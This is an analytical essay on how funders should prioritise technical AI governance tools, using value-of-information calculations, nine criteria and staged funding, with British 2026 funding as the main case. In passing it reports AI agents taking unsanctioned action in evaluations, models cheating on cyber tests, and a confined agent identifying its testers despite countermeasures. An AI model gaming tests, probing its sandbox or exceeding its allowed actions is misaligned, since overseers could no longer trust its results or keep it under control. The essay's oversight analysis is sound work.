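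Some infrastructure also serves many decisions at once. AISI open-sourced Inspect, its software for running AI evaluations, in 2024. A test in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a procedure for running the model on them, and a scorer. Researchers can change one part and keep the others, so a researcher testing biological knowledge does not have to rebuild software written for hacking tests. Wang and colleagues used Inspect to run AgentHarm. Shared software also makes results easier to repeat, because other researchers can run the same test in the same way.

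The practitioners Ojewale and colleagues interviewed all wanted more shared infrastructure. They suggested a central collection of tools and long-term funding for maintenance, and one proposed giving tools expiry dates. So their complaints about existing toolkits were not objections to generality itself. Inspect and Selenium are general because they do a common job and leave the user to decide what the result means. A general fairness score is riskier because its maker has already made that decision for users in very different situations.

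People can also learn from failed projects, but only if someone records what went wrong. DARPA's programme paid for user studies and published a retrospective, so later developers could learn when explanations had not helped. Most toolkits have no comparable record. A government that publishes a checklist and never asks who used it can't tell whether it worked.

General tools also need testing in each new setting. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a workshop talk that builds on the survey by Ojewale and colleagues, describes tests of language models in six languages, across which performance varied considerably. A regulator that relied on an English safety test could therefore be badly wrong about how the same model behaves in another language.

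### Britain's October 2026 package

The British government has funded both approaches. On 24 October 2026 it announced a package of AI measures ahead of the annual Budget. Two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The table lists the main security items, as described in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

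| Funding line | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Study what AI can do and its risks, test new systems and develop technical standards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Use AI to detect and track biological threats |
| Other biosecurity work | £65 million | Improve surveillance and develop medical countermeasures for priority pathogens |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
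| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Use AI agents to improve cyber defences |

These items add up to £415 million. Only AISI's share, about 29 per cent, is mainly for studying AI systems themselves. Most of the rest pays for defences that use AI. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists a further £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue.

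The vulnerability centre and the agentic unit have the clearest purposes, because someone has to decide which flaws to fix first and how to respond when an agent breaks into a hospital. In a few years, the government could check how many serious flaws the centre found before attackers did, and how quickly the owners of the affected systems fixed them. But the announcement does not require those owners to act, so the centre could do its job well and the flaws could still go unfixed.

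AISI's money is harder to judge because its purpose is so broad. It adds half as much again to the £240 million that the institute received in the 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. There is a good argument for this flexibility. In 2026 AISI had to rebuild its test environment after agents took unsanctioned action during its evaluations. Few people would have asked for money to do that in 2025, and a grant tied to a fixed list of tests might not have covered it. AISI has also shown that it can turn general funding into specific tools, such as Inspect and its simulated networks. Funding a new organisation with the same broad purpose and no such record would be much riskier.

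OpenAI and Anthropic will give the biosecurity lab up to £200 million in credits to use their models. The credits could let the lab do far more than its budget allows, but part of the government's biological defence will then depend on two companies whose models the government also tests.

Trusted third-party assurance, meaning independent checks that AI products work as claimed, did less well. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that the government's plan for it has no dedicated funding. techUK, a trade association, will help deliver the plan, so it has an interest in seeing it funded. The government can answer that an £80 million scheme for buying research and development now covers assurance. But the scheme also covers AI security, safe adoption, and health and care, so assurance projects will have to compete for the money.

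## How to choose which tools to build first

British assurance projects will compete with security, adoption and health projects for the same £80 million, so officials need a way to compare tools that do very different jobs. Money for testing AI is scarce elsewhere too. An opinion article, Mint's *AI oversight*, puts the UK AI Security Institute's annual budget at about £66 million and its American counterpart's at $10 million. A funder can start by asking how much a tool would improve the outcome of a decision.

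### What a test is worth to a release decision

The value of information is the expected payoff of the best action after seeing a result, averaged over the possible results, minus the expected payoff of the best action without it:

value of information = Σ P(result) × (best expected payoff given that result) − (best expected payoff with no result)

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing the model yields +10 if it is safe and −100 if it is dangerous, and holding it yields 0. Without a test, the expected payoff of releasing is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the company should hold the model.

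Now suppose the company can run a test that catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and clears 90 per cent of safe ones.

| The model | Test result | Probability | Payoff if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Pass | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | +10 |
| Safe | Fail | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | +10 |
| Dangerous | Pass | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | −100 |
| Dangerous | Fail | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | −100 |

The company should release a model that passes the test and hold one that fails. Its expected payoff is then 0.81 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 6.1. Without a test, its payoff would be 0, so the test is worth 6.1. A perfect test would be worth 9. If the test caught only 50 per cent of dangerous models, it would be worth 3.1.

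A test that gives some information is still worthless if no result would change the decision. If this test caught only 15 per cent of dangerous models, a pass would be slight evidence of safety, but not enough to justify a release, so the company would hold the model whatever the result. With these payoffs, the test is worth something only if it catches more than 19 per cent of dangerous models.

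The original test, with its 80 per cent detection rate, is also worth nothing if nobody has the power to hold the model, or if danger is very rare. If only 0.1 per cent of such models were dangerous, the company would release the model even after a failed test, because more than 99 per cent of the models that failed would be safe. The test can change the decision only if the chance of danger is between about 1.2 and 31 per cent. Below that range the company should release even after a fail, and above it the company should hold even after a pass.

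### Nine criteria

Most tools serve more than one decision, and some never reach the person who has to decide. A rough estimate of what a tool is worth has to include both facts:

value of building a tool ≈ N × q × v + S − C

Here *N* is the number of decisions the tool can inform before it goes out of date, *q* is the probability that it works and delivers a result in time to someone who can act, and *v* is the value of the information per decision, beyond what a cheaper method would provide. *S* covers side effects, good or bad, and *C* is the cost.

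Suppose the release test costs 10 to build, informs five decisions, and has a 60 per cent chance of getting its results to the decision-maker in time. Its net value is 5 × 0.6 × 6.1 − 10 = 8.3. If new models make it obsolete after two decisions, its net value falls to −2.7, although it is just as accurate.

Each part of the formula suggests questions to ask before funding a tool. They amount to nine targeting criteria, which are reasons to build one tool before another:

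1. Is there a named decision, and a named person or body that will make it?
2. Could a plausible result change what they do?
3. Are the error rates tolerable at the real base rate?
4. Will the result arrive before the decision?
5. Can the people running the tool get the access they need?
6. Will it work on people, or models, that try to defeat it?
7. Will it stay useful long enough to repay its cost?
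8. Does it help with other decisions, without creating new harms?
9. Is there no cheaper non-technical way to get the same result?

A British service that monitors government systems for security flaws comes close to meeting all of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports a minister's claim that the service helped cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Each system has an owner who can repair the flaws the service finds, and the government can measure whether repairs happen sooner.

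Access is harder to guarantee. AISI tests models under voluntary agreements. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. By mid-October AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but a funder should allow for the chance that a foreign government will block the testers' access just before an important release.

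A tool can also become unavailable because its owner has to make it safe. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI still had its highest-risk cyber tests on hold, and several of its teams were working on security.

Until recently, designers of these tools had to worry mainly about companies gaming them, but models can now game them too. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. In a separate experiment, an AI agent confined to a test environment worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of its operators, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. A test that depends on the model not knowing who is testing it may therefore not stay useful for long.

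The same is true of some monitoring methods. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Their limits are also poorly understood, so a funder would have to guess how long they would stay useful.

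### Scoring the seven tools

The table shows how well the tools meet the criteria as of December 2026. A score of 2 means a tool largely meets the criterion, 1 means it partly does, and 0 means it mostly fails.

| Tool | Decision | Could change it | Error | Timing | Access | Gaming | Useful life | Side effects | No cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audits | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
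| Compute thresholds | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Chip location checks | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cyber ranges | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| METR's time horizon | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Embedded assessors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Text watermarks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These scores are rough judgements, and a reasonable person could change many of them by a point. Adding up the rows would be a mistake because the main terms in the formula multiply. If a result can't change any decision, greater accuracy or a longer life adds nothing.

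Compute thresholds score highest because regulators have a clear use for them and developers know the number before training starts. But a high score doesn't mean a tool should get the next pound of funding. The thresholds already exist and counting operations costs little, so extra money would do more good spent on checking the figures developers report.

Chip location checks are a better candidate for new money. They would help the Bureau of Industry and Security decide which sites to visit, and they rely on the speed of light, which advances in AI will not change. The scores of 1 reflect false alarms near borders, chips that smugglers never connect, and governments skilled enough to defeat the checks. Unannounced visits could do part of the same job, so the bureau should compare the two methods in a trial before it pays for a worldwide network.

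New York's bias audits, by contrast, arrive on time, but a low ratio triggers no action, and employers influence both the data and whether the law applies. A better fairness formula would not be worth developing until the city fixed these legal problems.

Cyber ranges score 0 for useful life because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra completed every valid run of AISI's hardest range the first time it was used. They may still be worth building, since defenders have used the results and there is no obvious substitute. AISI can't hold a model back, but Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that it shares its findings with developers so that they can strengthen safeguards before release. The results can therefore inform a developer's decision about safeguards, though outsiders rarely learn whether a particular result changed it.

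METR's time horizon estimates for the most capable models are too uncertain to trigger any action. But forecasters, investors and governments can all use the full series of estimates, so a funder might reasonably support it as general research.

Embedded assessors have no zeros because people can change their questions when a model does something unexpected. They lose points mainly because the company controls their access and does not have to act on their findings. A larger team would do little to fix either problem. Text watermarks do worst on gaming, since a person who wants to deceive can rewrite the text or use an unmarked model.

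### When the criteria conflict

A quick test may be less accurate than a slow one. Suppose a company could run the 50 per cent test immediately, for a value of 3.1, or wait for the 80 per cent test, which has a value of 6.1 if it arrives in time. Waiting is better only if the slower test has more than about a 51 per cent chance of arriving in time (3.1 / 6.1). A funder that knows the release date can estimate this chance, which is one reason to involve the decision-maker early.

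Secrecy creates another conflict. Keeping a test secret, as the American government plans to do with its hacking test, makes it harder to game but also harder to check. One compromise would be to publish the method and a sample of the tasks, keep the rest secret, and have a second team of experts with security clearances check the test.

A tool built for one decision may also go out of date when that decision does. Shared software such as AISI's Inspect lasts longer, but officials can't answer their questions with it alone. A funder can pay for both, but should expect different evidence of success from each.

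The eighth criterion can conflict with itself. Extra data, such as the usage records that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects, might help with other decisions but also exposes more of the customers' business.

### Other ways to set priorities

**Effects on risk.** In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors proposed differential technology development, which means influencing the order in which technologies arrive. Funders and governments would delay technologies that increase risk and speed up those that reduce it. Technologies that reduce risk include safety technologies, which make a risky technology less dangerous, defensive technologies, which limit the harm it does, and substitutes, which offer similar benefits at lower risk, such as low-emission energy in place of fossil fuels.

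This principle counts direct protection, which the value of information can miss. Repairing a security flaw protects a hospital whether or not anyone delays a dangerous model, so the principle would favour Britain's new vulnerability centre even if its findings never influenced AI policy. But a measurement reduces risk only when someone acts on it, and the principle does not by itself require a funder to ask who will. It also depends on predicting a technology's effects, which is difficult for a tool with two uses. For example, a simulated network built to test a model's hacking ability could also be used to train a model to hack.

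**Readiness.** Feasibility taxonomies sort tools by how close they are to working. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 taxonomy of chip-based tools, found that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are also the least mature. A funder that backed only the most mature tools would never pay for these mechanisms. The taxonomy argues for starting work on them soon, because they would take years to develop and are practical only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips.

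In September, Ansari applied the same method to tools for controlling models in use. Major providers already use the basic technology for 15 of the 20 tools in their production systems. But that readiness assumes a cooperative company and users with limited skill. None of the 20 is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

The ratings also depend partly on judgement. A second person re-rated seven of the 20 tools, agreed on five, and differed by one step on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 with credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. Ansari reports both figures and cautions against reading too much into such a small sample.

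A ready tool may still have too high an error rate to be useful. Cloud companies can use patterns of power, network and processor use to recognise AI training, and classifiers have done so with 95 per cent accuracy when customers did not try to hide it. Suppose a classifier is right 95 per cent of the time about both training and other work, and that 1,000 of 100,000 computing jobs are AI training. It would flag 950 training jobs and 4,950 others, so only about 16 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Nobody has published a false-positive rate for detection from power use alone.

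Research bodies often start with a list of dangers. Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks* reports that Britain's Alan Turing Institute chose five: cyberattacks, democratic instability, misalignment, loss of human control, and chemical and biological misuse. Such a list helps a government notice what it has neglected, but each danger involves many decisions, from securing a laboratory to withdrawing a model, and a funder still has to choose among those decisions.

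**Gaps in current practice.** The AI Security Institute (AISI) has moved towards this approach. In 2024 it concentrated on testing systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models. Its May 2025 research agenda, summarised by techUK (2025), put more emphasis on developing better evaluation methods and on what industry, governments and the public did not know about AI. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, starts from how developers manage risk. It argues that AI progress has outpaced several of these practices, especially now that risks appear during development, and sets out the technical practices and controls that AISI considers most urgent.

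This approach has a clear audience in developers, who decide how to train and monitor their models, and it reflects three years of AISI's own testing. AISI does not want to make the practices compulsory, though it hopes they will later inform formal standards. Until they do, a developer can ignore even an urgent recommendation, so AISI's priorities would be more convincing if it also recorded which developers adopted each practice and what changed as a result.

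Reuel and colleagues deliberately do not rank the entries in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, the catalogue with the grid of capacities and targets. They also take no position on which governance proposals are desirable or effective. A funder can use the catalogue to find candidates and the nine criteria to help choose among them.

### Tools for pacing automated AI research

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. More than 1,300 people eventually signed.

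The letter asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi emphasises that the letter asks for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. Reece (2026) quotes a passage explaining that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight.

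The request does poorly on the first criterion because it doesn't specify who would decide to slow down or what evidence they would use. Fortune (2026) calls its language careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the regulatory environment. Vague language can attract more signatures, but engineers would need more detail to build a tool.

None of the possible decision-makers is ideal. Companies can pause their own work, as OpenAI has done. But researchers at Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI found that companies' public documents name no one who holds the power to pause a model, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) partly answered who holds this power. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public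 release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

Congress could create a legal power to slow the whole AI industry, but President Trump opposes slowing it and can veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, as Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so even if they all voted together, they could need as many as 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks measures such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection have better prospects, since they might attract large majorities in both parties.

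Two proposals define the decision more clearly. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer pause certain research if its model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would be told and would pause too. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, propose first setting thresholds for when automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

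Both proposals need tests of what models can do, and both would work better if companies could check on each other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the game in which two players would both gain from cooperating, but each has a reason to cheat. Suppose a company that secretly continues gains *G* if nobody notices and loses *L* if it is caught. Cheating does not pay if the probability of detection, *d*, satisfies

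d ≥ G / (G + L)

If the gain from a violation is 10 and the penalty is 30, a 25 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the penalty is 5, the chance has to be 67 per cent. A legislature can therefore make up for an inaccurate tool by raising the penalty, which may be much cheaper than designing new chips.

False alarms would limit this approach. If inspectors checked ten companies every month with a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false accusation in a year would be about 70 per cent (1 − 0.99^120). The agreement would need a second, more careful check before anyone imposed a penalty or ended their own pause.

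| Candidate tool | Decision it could serve | State of the tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports on automated research | Whether a danger threshold has been crossed | Possible now | Companies measure themselves |
| Fast incident reports | Whether to investigate or intervene | Possible now, with a law to require them | A company must notice the incident |
| Cloud monitoring | Whether a paused company is still training | Works with cooperative customers | Untested against deliberate evasion |
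| Chip metering and proof of training | Whether a rival country is keeping an agreement | Needs years of research | No working version ready for a treaty |
| Emergency shutdown | Whether to stop a system that is out of control | Unproven | Nobody knows whether it would work in practice |

Reporting should come first, because it is cheap and would help with other decisions even if nobody slowed AI research. Fist and colleagues describe the proposed FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fist and colleagues also want companies to voluntarily publish information about how far they have automated their research.

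Cloud monitoring should come next, starting with a trial in which experts try to disguise their work. The trial would have to cover the running of automated researchers as well as training. Automated researchers are finished models that read, write code and plan experiments, so a company could stop training and still run thousands of them, and a monitor that recognised only training would miss them.

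Chip metering does badly on timing but may still deserve some money now, because nobody could build it quickly in an emergency. A small research programme would keep the option open, but it would be premature to commit to putting meters in every chip. Britain's AI minister suggested in October that the country could use its experience in chip design to develop AI verification, though he announced no specific tool.

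Fist and colleagues use five criteria about the side effects of intervention. They want measures to target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and to be cheap or beneficial even if the feared risks never appear. Measures should also not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that others are likely to misuse. These criteria are worth adding for any tool that would give someone a new power, such as the power to shut down computers, because an unnecessary power can do harm for as long as it exists, while an unnecessary test wastes money.

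### Weak points in the method

People disagree about the payoffs, and the result depends heavily on them. Suppose the loss from releasing a dangerous model is 1,000 instead of 100. The 80 per cent test is worth nothing, because the company should hold the model even after a pass. A test would need to catch more than about 92 per cent of dangerous models to change the decision. If the loss is only 20, the company should release the model even if it has no test, and the test is worth 0.7.

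Two officials can agree on a test's accuracy and on the chance of danger but still disagree about whether to fund the test if they disagree about how bad a disaster would be. More calculation will not settle that dispute, but a funder can calculate each tool's value under several assumptions about severity and give priority to tools that are worth funding under most of them.

Companies and the public may also have different payoffs. A company that would bear only 20 of the 100 in harm would release the model if it had no test, but would hold back a model that failed one. The test raises the company's expected payoff by 0.7 and the public's by 7.1, from −1 to 6.1. This is a strong argument for public funding, since the company has little reason to pay for a test that mostly protects other people.

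Another difficulty is that some tools create decisions that did not exist before. A test is worth nothing if nobody can hold back a model. The power to hold back models would be worth 1 without a test, because the company could avoid the expected loss from releasing. Together, the power and the test are worth 7.1. A funder that assessed them separately might reject both. The tools requested in *Pacing the Frontier* have the same problem, because measuring dangerous progress is worth much more if someone can slow it, and the ability to slow it is worth much more if someone can measure it.

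Basic research on measurement serves many users rather than a single customer. AISI has shown that giving agents more computing power changes their measured ability and how fast AI appears to be improving. No single release decision would justify that study, but it affects how to interpret almost every agent test. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a similarly wide audience. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* explains that the report is not meant to make policy recommendations.

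The formula can still show why such work is worth funding. In the release example, each extra percentage point of detection is worth 0.1. If a better statistical method raised detection by two points in 50 similar decisions, it would be worth 10 in total, more than the 6.1 from a new test for one decision. But each user would gain only 0.2, so none would have much reason to pay for it. Basic research needs its own budget, and its funder should look for evidence that other people's tests have improved.

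### Funding in stages

Since most of these quantities are uncertain at the start, a funder should commit money gradually. At each stage, or gate, a project would have to answer a harder question to get the next payment:

1. **Decision.** The team names the decision and the decision-maker, who writes down what they would do after each possible result. The team also explains why a visit, a reporting duty or another simple method would not be enough.
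2. **Rehearsal.** The decision-maker works through invented results before anyone builds the tool. If they make the same choice every time, the project stops.
3. **Pilot.** An independent group measures the tool's errors at a realistic base rate, while another group tries to defeat it.
4. **Use.** The tool informs a real decision, and the team records whether the result arrived in time and what it changed.
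5. **Renewal.** On a date set in advance, the funder pays for maintenance, commissions a replacement or closes the tool down.

Stopping weak projects early can save a lot of money because the early stages are cheap. Suppose the first two stages cost £100,000, a pilot costs £900,000 and full deployment costs £9 million. If 40 per cent of projects reach the pilot and a quarter of those are deployed, the average cost per project is £1.36 million. Ten projects would cost about £13.6 million and produce one deployed tool on average, whereas deploying all ten would cost £100 million.

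Some projects should go through different gates. A team doing basic measurement research can't name one decision-maker, so the funder could instead ask whether other test builders would use the team's method. A team building hardware that takes a long time to develop could pass the first gate by naming a decision that someone may face in several years. These exceptions should have a separate, limited share of the budget, because otherwise teams will claim to be doing basic research to avoid the usual gates.

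AI changes quickly, so a tool that spends a year going through the gates may be obsolete before its pilot. The funder should therefore set a deadline for its own decisions as well as for the team's. The gates will also reject some good tools, and the funder can't tell how often this happens if it never sees rejected tools tried. It could estimate this by paying for pilots of a few rejected projects chosen at random.
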